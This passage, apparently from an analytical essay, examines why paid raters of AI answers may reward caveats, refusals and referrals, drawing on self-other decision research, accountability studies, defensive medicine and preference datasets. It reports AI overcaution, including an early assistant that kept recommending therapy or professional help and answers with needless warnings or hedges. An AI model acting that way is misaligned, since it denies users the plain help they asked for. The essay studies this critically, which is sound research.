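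Other medical results are less consistent. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* also asked a hypothetical question, about an intensive cancer drug with a 1% chance of benefit. Physicians were more likely to accept the drug themselves (7%) than to recommend it (3%), while healthy members of the public were more likely to recommend it (21%) than to accept it (10%). The public was less cautious for patients than for themselves if caution means avoiding harsh treatment, but more cautious if it means trying everything against a deadly cancer.

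Interviews about real prescribing also found a gap between what doctors choose for patients and what they would choose for themselves. In *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, most of the doctors said that at the risk level where they would prescribe preventive drugs to a patient, they would first try hard to change their own habits. One doctor, who prescribed the drugs from a risk of 3%, said, "If it is for prevention, I would not take any medication".

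### Choosing, advising and predicting

The doctors in Garcia-Retamero and Galesic's study decided for the patient, while those in Ubel's gave advice the patient could ignore. A caveat works like advice, because the reader can skip it. Limited evidence suggests that people are more cautious when the other person has the final say. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do we become more cautious for others*, cite a 2017 experiment by Eriksen and colleagues with large sums of money. People made the same decisions for others as for themselves, but in a scenario about jobs they advised others to take less risk.

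Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, suggest that advice might differ from personal choice because advisers tend to judge options by the one attribute that people generally consider most important. They presented 138 people with a hypothetical choice between two jobs that varied on two attributes. Some chose for themselves and others gave advice. The choosers weighted the two attributes more evenly than the advisers did.

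For the painkiller question, that attribute is presumably safety. Suppose, using invented scores out of ten, that the answer with the caveat gets 8 for safety and 4 for brevity, while the plain answer gets 5 for safety and 8 for brevity. Someone who weights the two equally prefers the plain answer, by 6.5 to 6. An adviser who puts 70% of the weight on safety prefers the answer with the caveat, by 6.8 to 5.9.

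In the earlier rule, w rises as k falls, because any weight added to safety has to come from something else. This doesn't require any special concern for the reader's health, since people do the same with jobs. This account also implies that raters should stop rewarding warnings when safety isn't the main point of the question. For example, a rater comparing two cake recipes should care mostly about how good the cake would be.

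Predicting what someone would choose is a different task from choosing for them or advising them. In *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* (2019), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney had the same people choose for themselves, choose for a stranger and predict the stranger's choice. Participants imagined having a condition such as paraplegia that would be permanent unless they took a treatment that would either cure or kill them. The cautious option was to live with the condition. The researchers lowered the chance of a cure step by step until the participant turned the treatment down.

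The 75 people in the largest experiment chose 9.3 points more cautiously for a stranger than for themselves, on a 100-point scale. They predicted that the stranger would be 4.7 points more cautious than they were, so on average only about half of the extra caution matched what they thought the stranger wanted. People who expected the stranger to be bolder tended to choose more boldly for them, but Garcia-Retamero and Galesic found no such link between predictions and choices among doctors.

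A vaccination experiment suggests that the self-other difference depends on what the other person wants. In *What Factors Moderate Self-Other Discrepancies in Decision Making?* (2016), young adults decided whether to buy a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus for themselves or for someone else. The difference was large and followed the social norm when the other person's preferences agreed with that norm.

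Severity also mattered in a smaller experiment by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in which 36 people considered conditions that included angina, headache and nausea. Participants were more cautious for a stranger than for themselves when the condition was severe, but slightly less cautious when it was moderate, although that difference was borderline. Few people would risk their own life to cure a headache, so they have little room to be more cautious for a stranger. The extra caution seems to appear mainly when people would take a big risk themselves.

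Caution for others seems to depend on the possible loss being a matter of health or safety, rather than simply growing with the size of the loss. When Batteux and colleagues offered 120 people hypothetical gambles of up to £1,000,000, they were no more cautious for a stranger than for themselves. A second experiment with 276 people used smaller sums and paid real bonuses. Across both experiments, people took *more* risk for others than for themselves when the amounts were large (d = 0.27, where positive values mean more risk) and the same risk when they were small.

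### Asking the adviser to take the other person's place

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic suggest that patients could get around their doctors' caution by asking what the doctor would do in their situation. Mendel, Hamann and colleagues (2010) had already tested that question in *'What would you do if you were me, doctor?'*, with 515 psychiatrists at a German congress. Each psychiatrist read one hypothetical case and took one of three randomly assigned roles: they imagined having the illness themselves, recommended a treatment in the ordinary way, or recommended one to a patient who had asked the question in the title.

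| Percentage choosing or recommending | For oneself | Ordinary recommendation | After the patient's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant now, instead of watchful waiting | 39.1% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| Long-acting antipsychotic injection, instead of tablets | 14.1% | 46.4% | 58.8% |

Asking the question did not close the gap in either case. For the injection, the gap widened by 12 points, though that could be chance. Mendel and colleagues regard waiting and tablets as the riskier options, because both are less effective and the patient with schizophrenia sometimes forgets to take medicine. By that standard, the psychiatrists were more cautious for patients than for themselves. Someone more worried about side effects than relapse would conclude that they were less cautious for patients.

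These gaps are unusually large. The standard conversion from percentages gives effect sizes of about −0.98 for depression and −0.92 for schizophrenia, compared with −0.35 and −0.32 for Ubel's two cases, −0.38 for the students' safety dilemmas, and −0.30 for the pooled medical effect. Professional routine probably explains much of the difference, since psychiatrists regularly face decisions like Mendel's, whereas Ubel's cases were designed to be unfamiliar. Raters who have worked through thousands of comparisons under the same instructions may also have developed routines.

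Mendel and colleagues also came close to measuring k. After choosing, the psychiatrists rated how unpleasant each treatment would be, from 1 to 6. The injection averaged 4.3 when they imagined receiving it and 3.6 when they recommended it to a patient in the ordinary way. The antidepressant averaged 3.5 and 3.0. Their ratings of how well the two treatments work hardly differed between roles, so the advisers discounted the unpleasantness for the patient but not the benefit.

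That discount does not explain the whole gap. The psychiatrists' role still strongly predicted their choice after the researchers controlled for these ratings and for the importance the psychiatrists placed on following treatment guidelines. But the psychiatrists gave the ratings after choosing, and they may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

Mendel and colleagues point out that the question is ambiguous, which could explain why it failed. A psychiatrist could take "If you were me" to mean having the patient's illness, history and values, or having the illness but otherwise remaining themselves. The psychiatrist is also still at work and responsible for the patient when answering. The same problems would apply to an instruction telling raters to imagine that they had asked the user's question. They would still be raters, and they would have to guess whether to imagine having their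 own medical history and values or the user's.

When Stone and colleagues asked students to predict what a friend would do in the safety dilemmas, the 12.5-point gap nearly disappeared. In the public health scenarios, however, the students overshot and predicted that their friends would be more careless than themselves, and doctors made a similar error about patients they had not yet met. Raters might therefore reward fewer caveats if asked which answer the user would pick instead of which answer is better, but they would be predicting the preferences of someone they know nothing about.

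## When the person choosing has to answer for the choice

Most of the Spanish doctors who chose cautious treatments for their patients cited fear of legal consequences. That is a worry about what might happen to the doctor, and it doesn't require any special concern for the patient. Researchers therefore distinguish accountability from *responsibility*, which means only that one person's choice determines what another person gets.

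A paid rater has a little responsibility, because each comparison slightly changes an assistant that strangers will use. The rater never learns whether any of them came to harm, but may well hear from a supervisor about the rating.

### Responsibility without a reviewer

Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, studied responsibility with almost no accountability. They recruited 144 people at a laboratory in Munich. A third faced 40 choices between safer and riskier options for themselves alone. Another third faced the same choices for themselves and a stranger in the room, who always received the same amount as they did. The remaining third were those strangers, who marked each choice as satisfactory or not. The people choosing knew that they would never see the marks and that the marks would not affect anyone's pay.

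Responsibility made people about 8 percentage points more likely to pick the safe option when only gains were at stake, but about 3 points less likely when only losses were. In a second experiment, it made people more willing to gamble when the chance of winning was small. Pahlke and colleagues conclude that responsibility doesn't make people cautious in general, and suggest that it exaggerates the pattern people already show when choosing alone, which is to be careful with likely gains and unlikely losses, and bold with unlikely gains and likely losses.

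This suggestion would support the explanation of caveats. The harm that a caveat prevents is usually an unlikely loss, so someone who has to answer for the choice should take extra care to prevent it. (The risk-as-feelings hypothesis predicts the reverse.) However, the losses in these experiments came from 50–50 gambles, so the suggestion is untested for unlikely losses.

### Adding a reviewer

In *Risk taking by agents*, Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014) added a reviewer who could pay for good decisions. Each investment started with 100 points, worth €1. Any point put into a risky asset had a one-third chance of earning a 250% profit and a two-thirds chance of being lost, for an average profit of 16.7%. Forty-four people invested their own points, and 100 "agents" each invested an anonymous partner's points. The agents gained nothing from the investment itself.

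Some agents faced no review. Others knew their partner could reward them with up to 100 points after seeing the decision but before learning how the investment turned out. A third group knew their partner would see both the decision and the result before setting the reward. Everyone invested five times, and each agent kept the same partner.

| Whose points, and what review | Share put at risk, round 1 | Estimated difference from unreviewed agents, round 1 | Same, round 5 |
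|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 54% | −25 | −3 |
| Partner's, no review | 70% | – | – |
| Partner's, reward set before the result | 50% | −29 | −32 |
| Partner's, reward set after the result | 57% | −20 | −5 |

(The shares follow from the average profits that the paper reports. The estimated differences are in points and are larger than the raw gaps because the statistical model allows for people who hit the limit of 0 or 100.)

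Without a review, people took more risk with a partner's money than with their own. Either kind of review removed that difference in the first round, although the estimate for rewards set after the result fell just short of statistical significance. By the fifth round, investment had converged in every condition except the one where partners judged agents before the result. Those agents still invested far less, and the difference between them and people investing for themselves was statistically significant.

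The agents whose partners could see only how much they put at risk are the closest to raters, because a supervisor who checks a rating doesn't know what happened to the reader either. Those partners had little else to judge. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a review can make people more careful for others than for themselves. The evidence is still thin, because the 100 agents were spread over three conditions, and Pollmann and colleagues warn that earlier rewards and luck influenced the later rounds. The agents also answered to the person whose money was at stake, whereas a rater answers to an employer.

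The instructions may matter as much as the review. Eriksen and Kvaløy had earlier used the same investment task and found that people were more cautious with other people's money. Pollmann and colleagues can only speculate about why, but they note that the earlier instructions included the sentence "The investor is your client", while their own referred neutrally to another participant. The financial advisers in Mayiwar's study, who showed some signs of caution, were also choosing for clients.

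### Having to explain the choice

Another form of accountability had nearly the opposite effect. In the experiment that Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012) describe in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, people again made choices that affected themselves and a passive recipient, but some had to justify their choices. According to Pollmann and colleagues, they did so to the recipient in person after the experiment. This reduced *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so people accepted more gambles that could end either way. It made no difference when only gains or only losses were possible. (In their later paper on large sums, Batteux and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that accountability *reduces* risk-taking, which is not what it found.)

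Pollmann and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of accountability make agents think about different things. An agent who hopes for a reward thinks about what the partner would want, while an agent who has to explain a choice looks for one that is easy to defend. Turning down a good gamble just because losing would feel bad is hard to defend.

Having to explain a choice can also reduce risk-taking. Lefebvre and Vieider (2012), in *Reining in Excessive Risk Taking by Executives*, put people in the role of chief executives whose stock options encouraged them to take more risk than their shareholders would like. They told one group that they might have to justify their decision-making to the shareholders, and Pollmann and colleagues report that this reduced the excessive risk-taking. Together, the results suggest that accountability moves people toward whatever option they expect to be able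 to defend, whether bolder or safer.

Accountability may not reduce loss aversion, though. *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (Vieider, 2009) attributed the reduction to the greater mental effort people make when they expect to justify themselves. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) found no effect in two experiments, whether people expected to answer for their reasoning or for their results. The researchers then repeated Vieider's study as closely as they could, with almost twice as many participants, and again found no effect. A Bayesian test favoured the conclusion that there was no difference.

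A finding about accountability also failed to replicate in research on *escalating commitment*, the habit of putting more resources into a failing project. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt from 2021 to reproduce the original study and marks it as failed. The researchers followed the original closely, then tried a stronger form of accountability.

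These failures do little to help the explanation of caveats, because they remove some evidence that accountability makes people bolder but add none that it makes them more careful. They also suggest that telling participants they will have to explain themselves can be a weak intervention. The null results may not apply to raters, since a rater whose next month's work depends on passing checks has more at stake than a student who expects a short conversation with an experimenter.

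### Credit, blame and the sure option

*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk*, a 2018 paper from East China Normal University, reports two tests of the idea that people who choose for others seek credit for sure gains and avoid blame for sure losses. As predicted, people chose the safe option more often for others than for themselves when gains were at stake, but their choices over losses were the same for both. The difference over gains disappeared when both options had uncertain outcomes.

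That last result makes the theory hard to apply to the painkiller question. Neither answer guarantees that the reader will be well, so the rater has no sure option to pick on the reader's behalf. But the rater may have a sure option for their own record, if no reviewer ever objects to a sensible-sounding warning. In that case, the rater's own position explains the choice, and the reader's risk has little to do with it.

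### Careful thought or conformity

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know from the start that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their decision, but whose views they don't know. Because they can't predict the audience's objections, they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning from several sides. People who know what the audience thinks can satisfy it more easily by agreeing.

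The effect of accountability also depends on whether others judge the decision's process or its outcome. People who must explain how they decided have a reason to consider all the evidence, while people judged only by results can't control luck and may concentrate on avoiding a bad result. The audience may also be unfair. Pollmann and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which people rated a decision maker as more competent when a random draw turned out well.

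Losecaat Vermeer and colleagues built this distinction into their experiment with students who had just won or lost €1.20. Of the 77 students assigned to gamble for another student, 39 knew that the other student would rate only the final sum, and 38 knew that the choices leading to it would be rated too. A good rating earned the gambler €1. A recent win or loss had the least influence on the group judged only on the final sum. Being judged on their choices as well brought people closer to the way they gambled for themselves. If the same applied to AI raters, a supervisor who reviewed the reasons for each choice might narrow the gap between raters and end users. But every student who gambled for someone else faced some review, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with none.

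In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) found signs of conformity among account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies. They took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, a task close to their normal jobs. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

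Rating work meets few of the conditions for careful thought. Raters can learn a good deal about their reviewers' views from written guidelines. Comparing a rater's pick with a colleague's checks the pick but not the reasoning, unless the employer also asks for an explanation. Lerner and Tetlock's review therefore gives more reason to expect conformity than careful thought about the reader. It doesn't show whether raters would conform by adding caveats or by removing them.

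### Defensive medicine

Professionals who fear blame may make what researchers call a *defensive decision*, choosing the option that protects them over the one they think is best. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania who were at high risk of being sued, such as surgeons, obstetricians and radiologists. About two-thirds (824 doctors) replied, and 93% of them said they practised defensive medicine.

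The survey distinguished two kinds of defensive behaviour. *Assurance behaviour* means doing more than the doctor thinks necessary, such as ordering an extra test or referring the patient to another doctor, and 92% of the doctors reported it. Of those who practised defensive medicine, 43% said their most recent defensive act was using a scan that was not clinically needed. *Avoidance behaviour* means staying away from risky procedures or patients, and 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice in such ways in the previous three years.

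An added referral in an assistant's answer resembles assurance behaviour in medicine, and a refusal resembles avoidance. An unneeded referral, like an unneeded scan, can waste time and money, while a refusal leaves the reader without an answer, as a doctor who won't operate leaves the patient without treatment. Fear of blame might lead raters to reward both, which could explain why they like refusals as well as caveats. It doesn't explain why they dislike hedges, unless they think an uncertain answer looks like a mistake.

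The figures probably overstate how much fear changes doctors' decisions, because the doctors described their own motives during a crisis over the cost of malpractice insurance, when they had a reason to complain about lawsuits. Raters also don't face anything like a lawsuit, since a reader harmed by a bad answer won't trace it back to the person who rated it. If raters are defensive, it would have to be because their employer checks their work.

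### How employers check raters

Some of those checks are public. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a client can reject a piece of work and withhold payment. Clients can also restrict tasks to workers with a high approval rate, so a worker with a few rejections may lose access to future jobs.

OpenAI selected raters more carefully for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Part of the test measured how often an applicant's comparisons matched the researchers', with a flexible cutoff at 75%, so an applicant who wanted the job had good reason to guess what the researchers would prefer. Once hired, the raters agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, so even conscientious raters could expect to disagree with a colleague more than a quarter of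 the time.

Agreement scores can change ratings even if nobody has a strong view about caveats. Suppose a rater prefers the plain answer about painkillers but expects 60% of colleagues to pick the one with the caveat. Picking the caveat will match a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time, and picking the plain answer only 40%. If the rater's pay depends on matching, it is better to pick the caveat every time. If all the raters reason this way, a 60% preference produces unanimous ratings, which the employer may take for excellent data.

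If raters expect their colleagues to prefer the plain answer, the same arithmetic favors choosing it. An agreement score therefore amplifies whatever raters believe about each other, and it would lead them to choose answers with caveats only if they already believed caveats were popular.

The workers who supplied HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which raters tended to prefer refusals, faced looser checks on their choices. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they spot-checked the workers' writing but did not select workers by how often they agreed with anyone about which answer was better. Researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Some workers came through Mechanical Turk and may still have worried about having their work rejected. But the workers are unlikely to have preferred refusals for fear of failing an agreement check, so the apparent caution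 in this well-known dataset, at least, probably has another explanation.

### What the rater stands to lose

Accountability favours caveats if a rater has more to lose by leaving one out than by rewarding one that nobody needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer faults the rater 2% of the time for choosing an answer without a caveat, and that each fault costs the rater 50 in lost work. The reviewer faults needless caveats more often, 10% of the time, but only with a mild comment that costs the rater 2. The expected costs are

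plain answer: 0.02 × 50 = 1.0

answer with the caveat: 0.10 × 2 = 0.2.

A rater who cares only about their own record would pick the caveat every time, whatever they think is best for the user, even though the reviewer complains about needless caveats five times as often as about missing ones.

A rater who also cares about the user will sometimes reject a caveat. In the rule for when a rater accepts a caveat, w × p × L + a > k × c, the penalty term a is now the difference between the two expected costs, or 0.8, if we measure penalties and harms in the same units. Suppose this rater weighs the user's interests exactly as the user does, so that w and k are both 1, and that the burden of reading the caveat, c, is also 1. The user wants the caveat only if its expected benefit, p × L, is above 1, but the rater accepts it if the benefit is above 0.2. The rater therefore accepts the painkiller caveat,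 which has a benefit of 0.5, but rejects a reminder with a benefit of 0.1.

This result depends on the difference between a penalty of 50 and a penalty of 2. That difference is plausible for medical questions, because a reviewer can easily name the harm that a missing warning might have caused, while a needless one only wastes a few seconds. However, the employer decides what reviewers punish, and could reverse the effect. If the rater's penalty for each needless caveat were 15 instead of 2, the expected penalty would be 1.5 for rewarding a caveat and 1.0 for leaving it out. The penalty term would become −0.5, and the rater would reject caveats with a benefit between 1 and 1.5, even though users want them.

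Ouyang and colleagues told OpenAI's raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they compared answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The instructions also listed avoiding long, rambling answers as part of being helpful. A rater who feared a reviewer applying those instructions might well have marked down an extra line about kidney disease during training, then rewarded the same line in the evaluation.

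Accountability can explain a preference for caveats only if there is evidence that reviewers punish missing warnings more than needless ones. Companies rarely publish how often their reviewers fault each kind of mistake, or what the consequences are for the rater. Unlike concern for the reader, accountability predicts that the same raters will quickly stop rewarding needless warnings if an employer starts to penalise those warnings, even though the risk to the reader stays the same.

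## What paid raters reward

The self-other explanation of why raters reward caveats assumes that they choose on someone else's behalf. In several of the best-known datasets, raters write the questions themselves, so they aren't obviously choosing for anyone else. Interpreting what raters reward therefore requires knowing whose question they were judging, who paid them, and what their employer told them to prefer.

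### Whose question the rater judges

InstructGPT and Anthropic's HH-RLHF matter because they describe their raters in unusual detail. Both date from the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and neither shows how companies collect data today.

InstructGPT is the clearest case of rating for other people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took about 80% of the prompts for their reward model from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest. Contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing how the answer would be used. Some customers were building products for their own users, so the eventual reader could be two steps away from the rater. Few of the prompts invited a caveat. In the one sample where raters recorded whether a prompt asked for advice, 3.9% did.

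*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the HH-RLHF dataset was collected. Workers from Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork wrote their own messages to a model, asking for help or advice on whatever they liked. At each turn they chose one of two replies and continued the conversation from it. At one stage roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, so findings from this widely used dataset may partly reflect the tastes of very few people.

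Two later projects also had raters start their own conversations. For PRISM, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. The participants talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial issues, and scored the answers. For Community Alignment, released in 2025, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues gave paid raters in five countries a similar task, with four answers to choose from at each turn. Some raters wrote the opening prompt, and others received one so that several people could judge the same answers. Both projects aimed to record how people's own preferences differ, not to enforce a company's rules.

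The raters for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, judged answers to ready-made prompts, many of which asked for help with something harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that its crowdworkers worked regular eight-hour weekdays, so they had steady jobs to lose. Their estimated pay was $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least roughly double the local average.

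Unpaid people supply preference data too. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing models, type their own questions and vote on the answers. Users of the chat application described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compare answers during their own conversations and can skip a comparison. Reddit users vote on comments on other people's posts.

| | Own question | Someone else's question |
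|---|---|---|
| **Paid** | HH-RLHF, PRISM, most of Community Alignment | Most of InstructGPT, PKU-SafeRLHF |
| **Unpaid** | LMArena | Reddit |

Paid raters who write their own questions are not really choosing for themselves either. Someone who makes up a question about ibuprofen and paracetamol for pay probably has no headache and won't take either drug. The chance of harm, p, is then zero in the rule for when a rater accepts a caveat, w × p × L + a > k × c, but the rater still has to read the extra line. Unless they picture a real reader or worry about a reviewer, they should reject every caveat. These raters are equally poor stand-ins for end users and for the people in experiments who chose for a friend or a patient.

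### What employers asked for

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT told raters that when two answers were about equally helpful, they should ask which was more likely to harm an end user. In borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was helping *them*. The first question makes the rating a surrogate decision. The second resembles "What would you do if you were me?", which did not make the psychiatrists in Mendel and colleagues' study any less cautious for their patients.

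The same instructions let raters prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. A rater in that evaluation who picked the painkiller answer with the caveat could have been following these instructions.

Anthropic mostly let workers use their own idea of helpfulness, but in its detailed instructions it praised a model answer for qualifying its advice "in an appropriately humble way". The question was how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the answer gave brief advice and then told the reader to see a veterinarian, breeder or trainer about any serious problems. Anthropic added that the assistant should be humbler still on important or sensitive questions and "encourage you to seek expert advice". Here "you" casts the worker as the person being advised, so a worker could have rewarded referrals without thinking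 of a stranger. But Anthropic also told workers that someone with a practical question just wants a concise response.

For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, then picked the *more harmful* of two replies. In the released data, however, the reply marked "chosen" is the one people judged harmless, according to the description of a copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic must therefore have reversed the workers' picks. (*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says only that workers labelled the reply they considered more helpful or harmless.) A worker who correctly picked advice on poisoning someone as the more harmful reply thus appears in the data to have preferred the refusal, although the worker was judging harm and not choosing on anyone's behalf.

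These comparisons make up about 44,000 of the 162,000 that Bai and colleagues collected. They probably include most of the cases where one reply complied with a violent or illegal request. Raters' apparent preference for refusals in HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence that they are cautious, because much of it results from the task Anthropic set.

Training on this mixture also produced a habit that users complain about: early versions of Anthropic's assistant kept recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed training that put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Refusing is enough to score well on most provocative prompts, and it is easier to learn than being useful. An assistant can apparently develop a habit of needless referrals even if no rater ever preferred a referral to a plain answer.

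### How to read preferences out of the data

A reward model gives a score without a reason, so researchers can't learn directly from it what raters reward. If they test features chosen in advance, such as politeness, they find only what they thought to look for. Movva and colleagues instead used a three-step method to identify the features from the data.

1. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these differences from just 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of a feature, and a negative value that the second does.
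2. Another language model reads five pairs with a high value on one feature and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "refuses user's request". A further model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
3. For each remaining feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts which answer the rater picked.

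The regression is

Pr(first answer wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ turns the sum into a probability with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient β gives the effect of the feature at a given difference in length. This matters because raters in many datasets prefer longer answers, and a feature that tends to come with length would otherwise get credit for it.

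Movva and colleagues convert β into the difference in win rate between the answer with more of the feature and the one with less. If the two are otherwise evenly matched, a difference of −14 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins about 57%. As in the earlier worked example, training can turn even this modest dislike into near-total avoidance.

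Two checks suggest the features are real. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Three outside researchers also found all 47 features they reviewed easy to interpret.

The features explain some datasets much better than others, though. On PRISM, they achieved 77% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so the list omits most of what guided those workers' choices. Some of what is missing may depend on the prompt, because the method uses only the answers. Adding information about how answer and prompt interact improved a related prediction more for HH-RLHF than on average. If raters like a warning about blood thinners but dislike one about swallowing tablets with water, the method would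 average the two reactions.

### Refusals win when the request is harmful

The table gives the results most relevant to caution. Each figure is the change in win rate for an answer with the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
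| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the reader's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 |
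| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

The preference for refusing harmful requests is strongest in PKU-SafeRLHF, where raters were paid to judge other people's prompts. This doesn't clearly support the proposed explanation, because the danger in these requests is often to a third party. Someone who refuses to explain how to conceal a crime is protecting the victim, not making a choice for the person who asked. The experiments on self-other differences measured how people treat the person they choose for, so they don't predict how a rater will weigh that person's wishes against a stranger's safety.

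Raters also dislike refusals when the request isn't dangerous. In PRISM, answers that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, and answers that asserted a strong opinion lost 8. An informative answer of several sentences gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. PRISM raters preferred the assistant to discuss abortion or religion in substance and in a neutral tone.

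PRISM may help explain why the "I am an AI" disclaimer has faded while referrals have survived. Answers that didn't mention being an AI had an estimated win rate 8 points higher, and avoiding the phrase "As an AI" was associated with a win rate about 5 points higher. These effects are small and come from a single dataset, but they suggest that raters don't like every kind of protective wording.

### Hedges usually lose

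Raters in HH-RLHF preferred refusals over harmful replies, but they penalised expressions of uncertainty just as strongly. A general wish to protect the reader would explain both preferences only if expressing uncertainty were bad for the reader, and it usually isn't when the uncertainty is honest.

The HH-RLHF result is less damaging than it first appears, because the feature mixes hedges with failures to answer. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest matching feature described answers that deflect the question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Models in 2022 often did this. A worker who asked for a recipe and got a confused reply had good reason to pick the other reply, whatever they thought about risk. The similar PRISM feature also describes responses that express uncertainty instead of answering.

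Community Alignment comes closer to testing answers that qualify their advice but still give it. Making advice depend on the reader's circumstances changed the win rate by only one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that raters mainly penalize answers that give them nothing to use, and may tolerate a qualification that leaves the advice intact, such as the caveat in the painkiller example.

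In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that datasets of human preferences are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. They also found that language models seldom volunteered doubt, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

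In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2024, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Assertive wording made the workers less likely to notice factual mistakes. Because the researchers controlled the assertiveness, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation in old preference data. It also suggests a reason for the bias unrelated to choosing for others, which is that a rater who can't check a claim may take confidence as a sign of truth.

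Later work found the same tendency in reward models, which are trained on human ratings. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 that these models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the answers were.

OpenAI's raters, by contrast, may have rewarded hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge, but they didn't measure this. Anthropic also asked for humility, yet its workers still tended to reject uncertain replies. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had selected raters partly for agreeing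 with its researchers, in which case the raters who rewarded hedges were applying the company's policy.

These results don't support the claim that raters reward caveats. Raters favour refusals mostly when the request is harmful, and they usually mark hedges down. A caveat warns of harm, as a refusal does, but it also makes an answer less clean, as a hedge does, so we can't infer from these results how raters will judge it.

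### Caution in the advice itself

The best sign that raters like prudence is that answers recommending "traditional, cautious choices that respect authority" gained 17 points in Community Alignment. Answers that recommended gradual preparation before acting gained 13 points. These features describe what the assistant recommends, so an answer can have them without containing a warning. They also combine caution with other things, such as respect for tradition, and the preference for traditional, cautious choices varied in size between countries.

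Even if the result holds, it barely supports the proposed explanation. Community Alignment raters mostly judged answers to conversations they had started themselves, so if they prefer cautious recommendations there, that preference doesn't depend on choosing for someone else. To support the explanation, we would need to see a stronger preference for caution among people judging advice for a stranger.

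Reddit voters are a rough example of such people. They judge replies to someone else's post and have no employer to please, so the penalty term a should be close to zero and any extra concern for the other person should stand out. Movva and colleagues found little sign of that concern. Cautionary and corrective advice made no difference to the win rate, while suggesting cautious alternatives to bold actions or specific products lowered it by an estimated 4 points. In one result that does favour caution, Reddit voters preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, which raters in Community Alignment disliked.

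Reddit voters also reward things that a paid rater would not. Slang raised the win rate by 7 points, and anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance raised it by 10. Many voters are there to be entertained, and a reply that amuses them may be useless to the person who asked. The data are also selective, because Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. The absence of extra caution on Reddit is therefore only mild evidence against a general tendency to protect strangers.

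### Why the data can't settle what raters think of caveats

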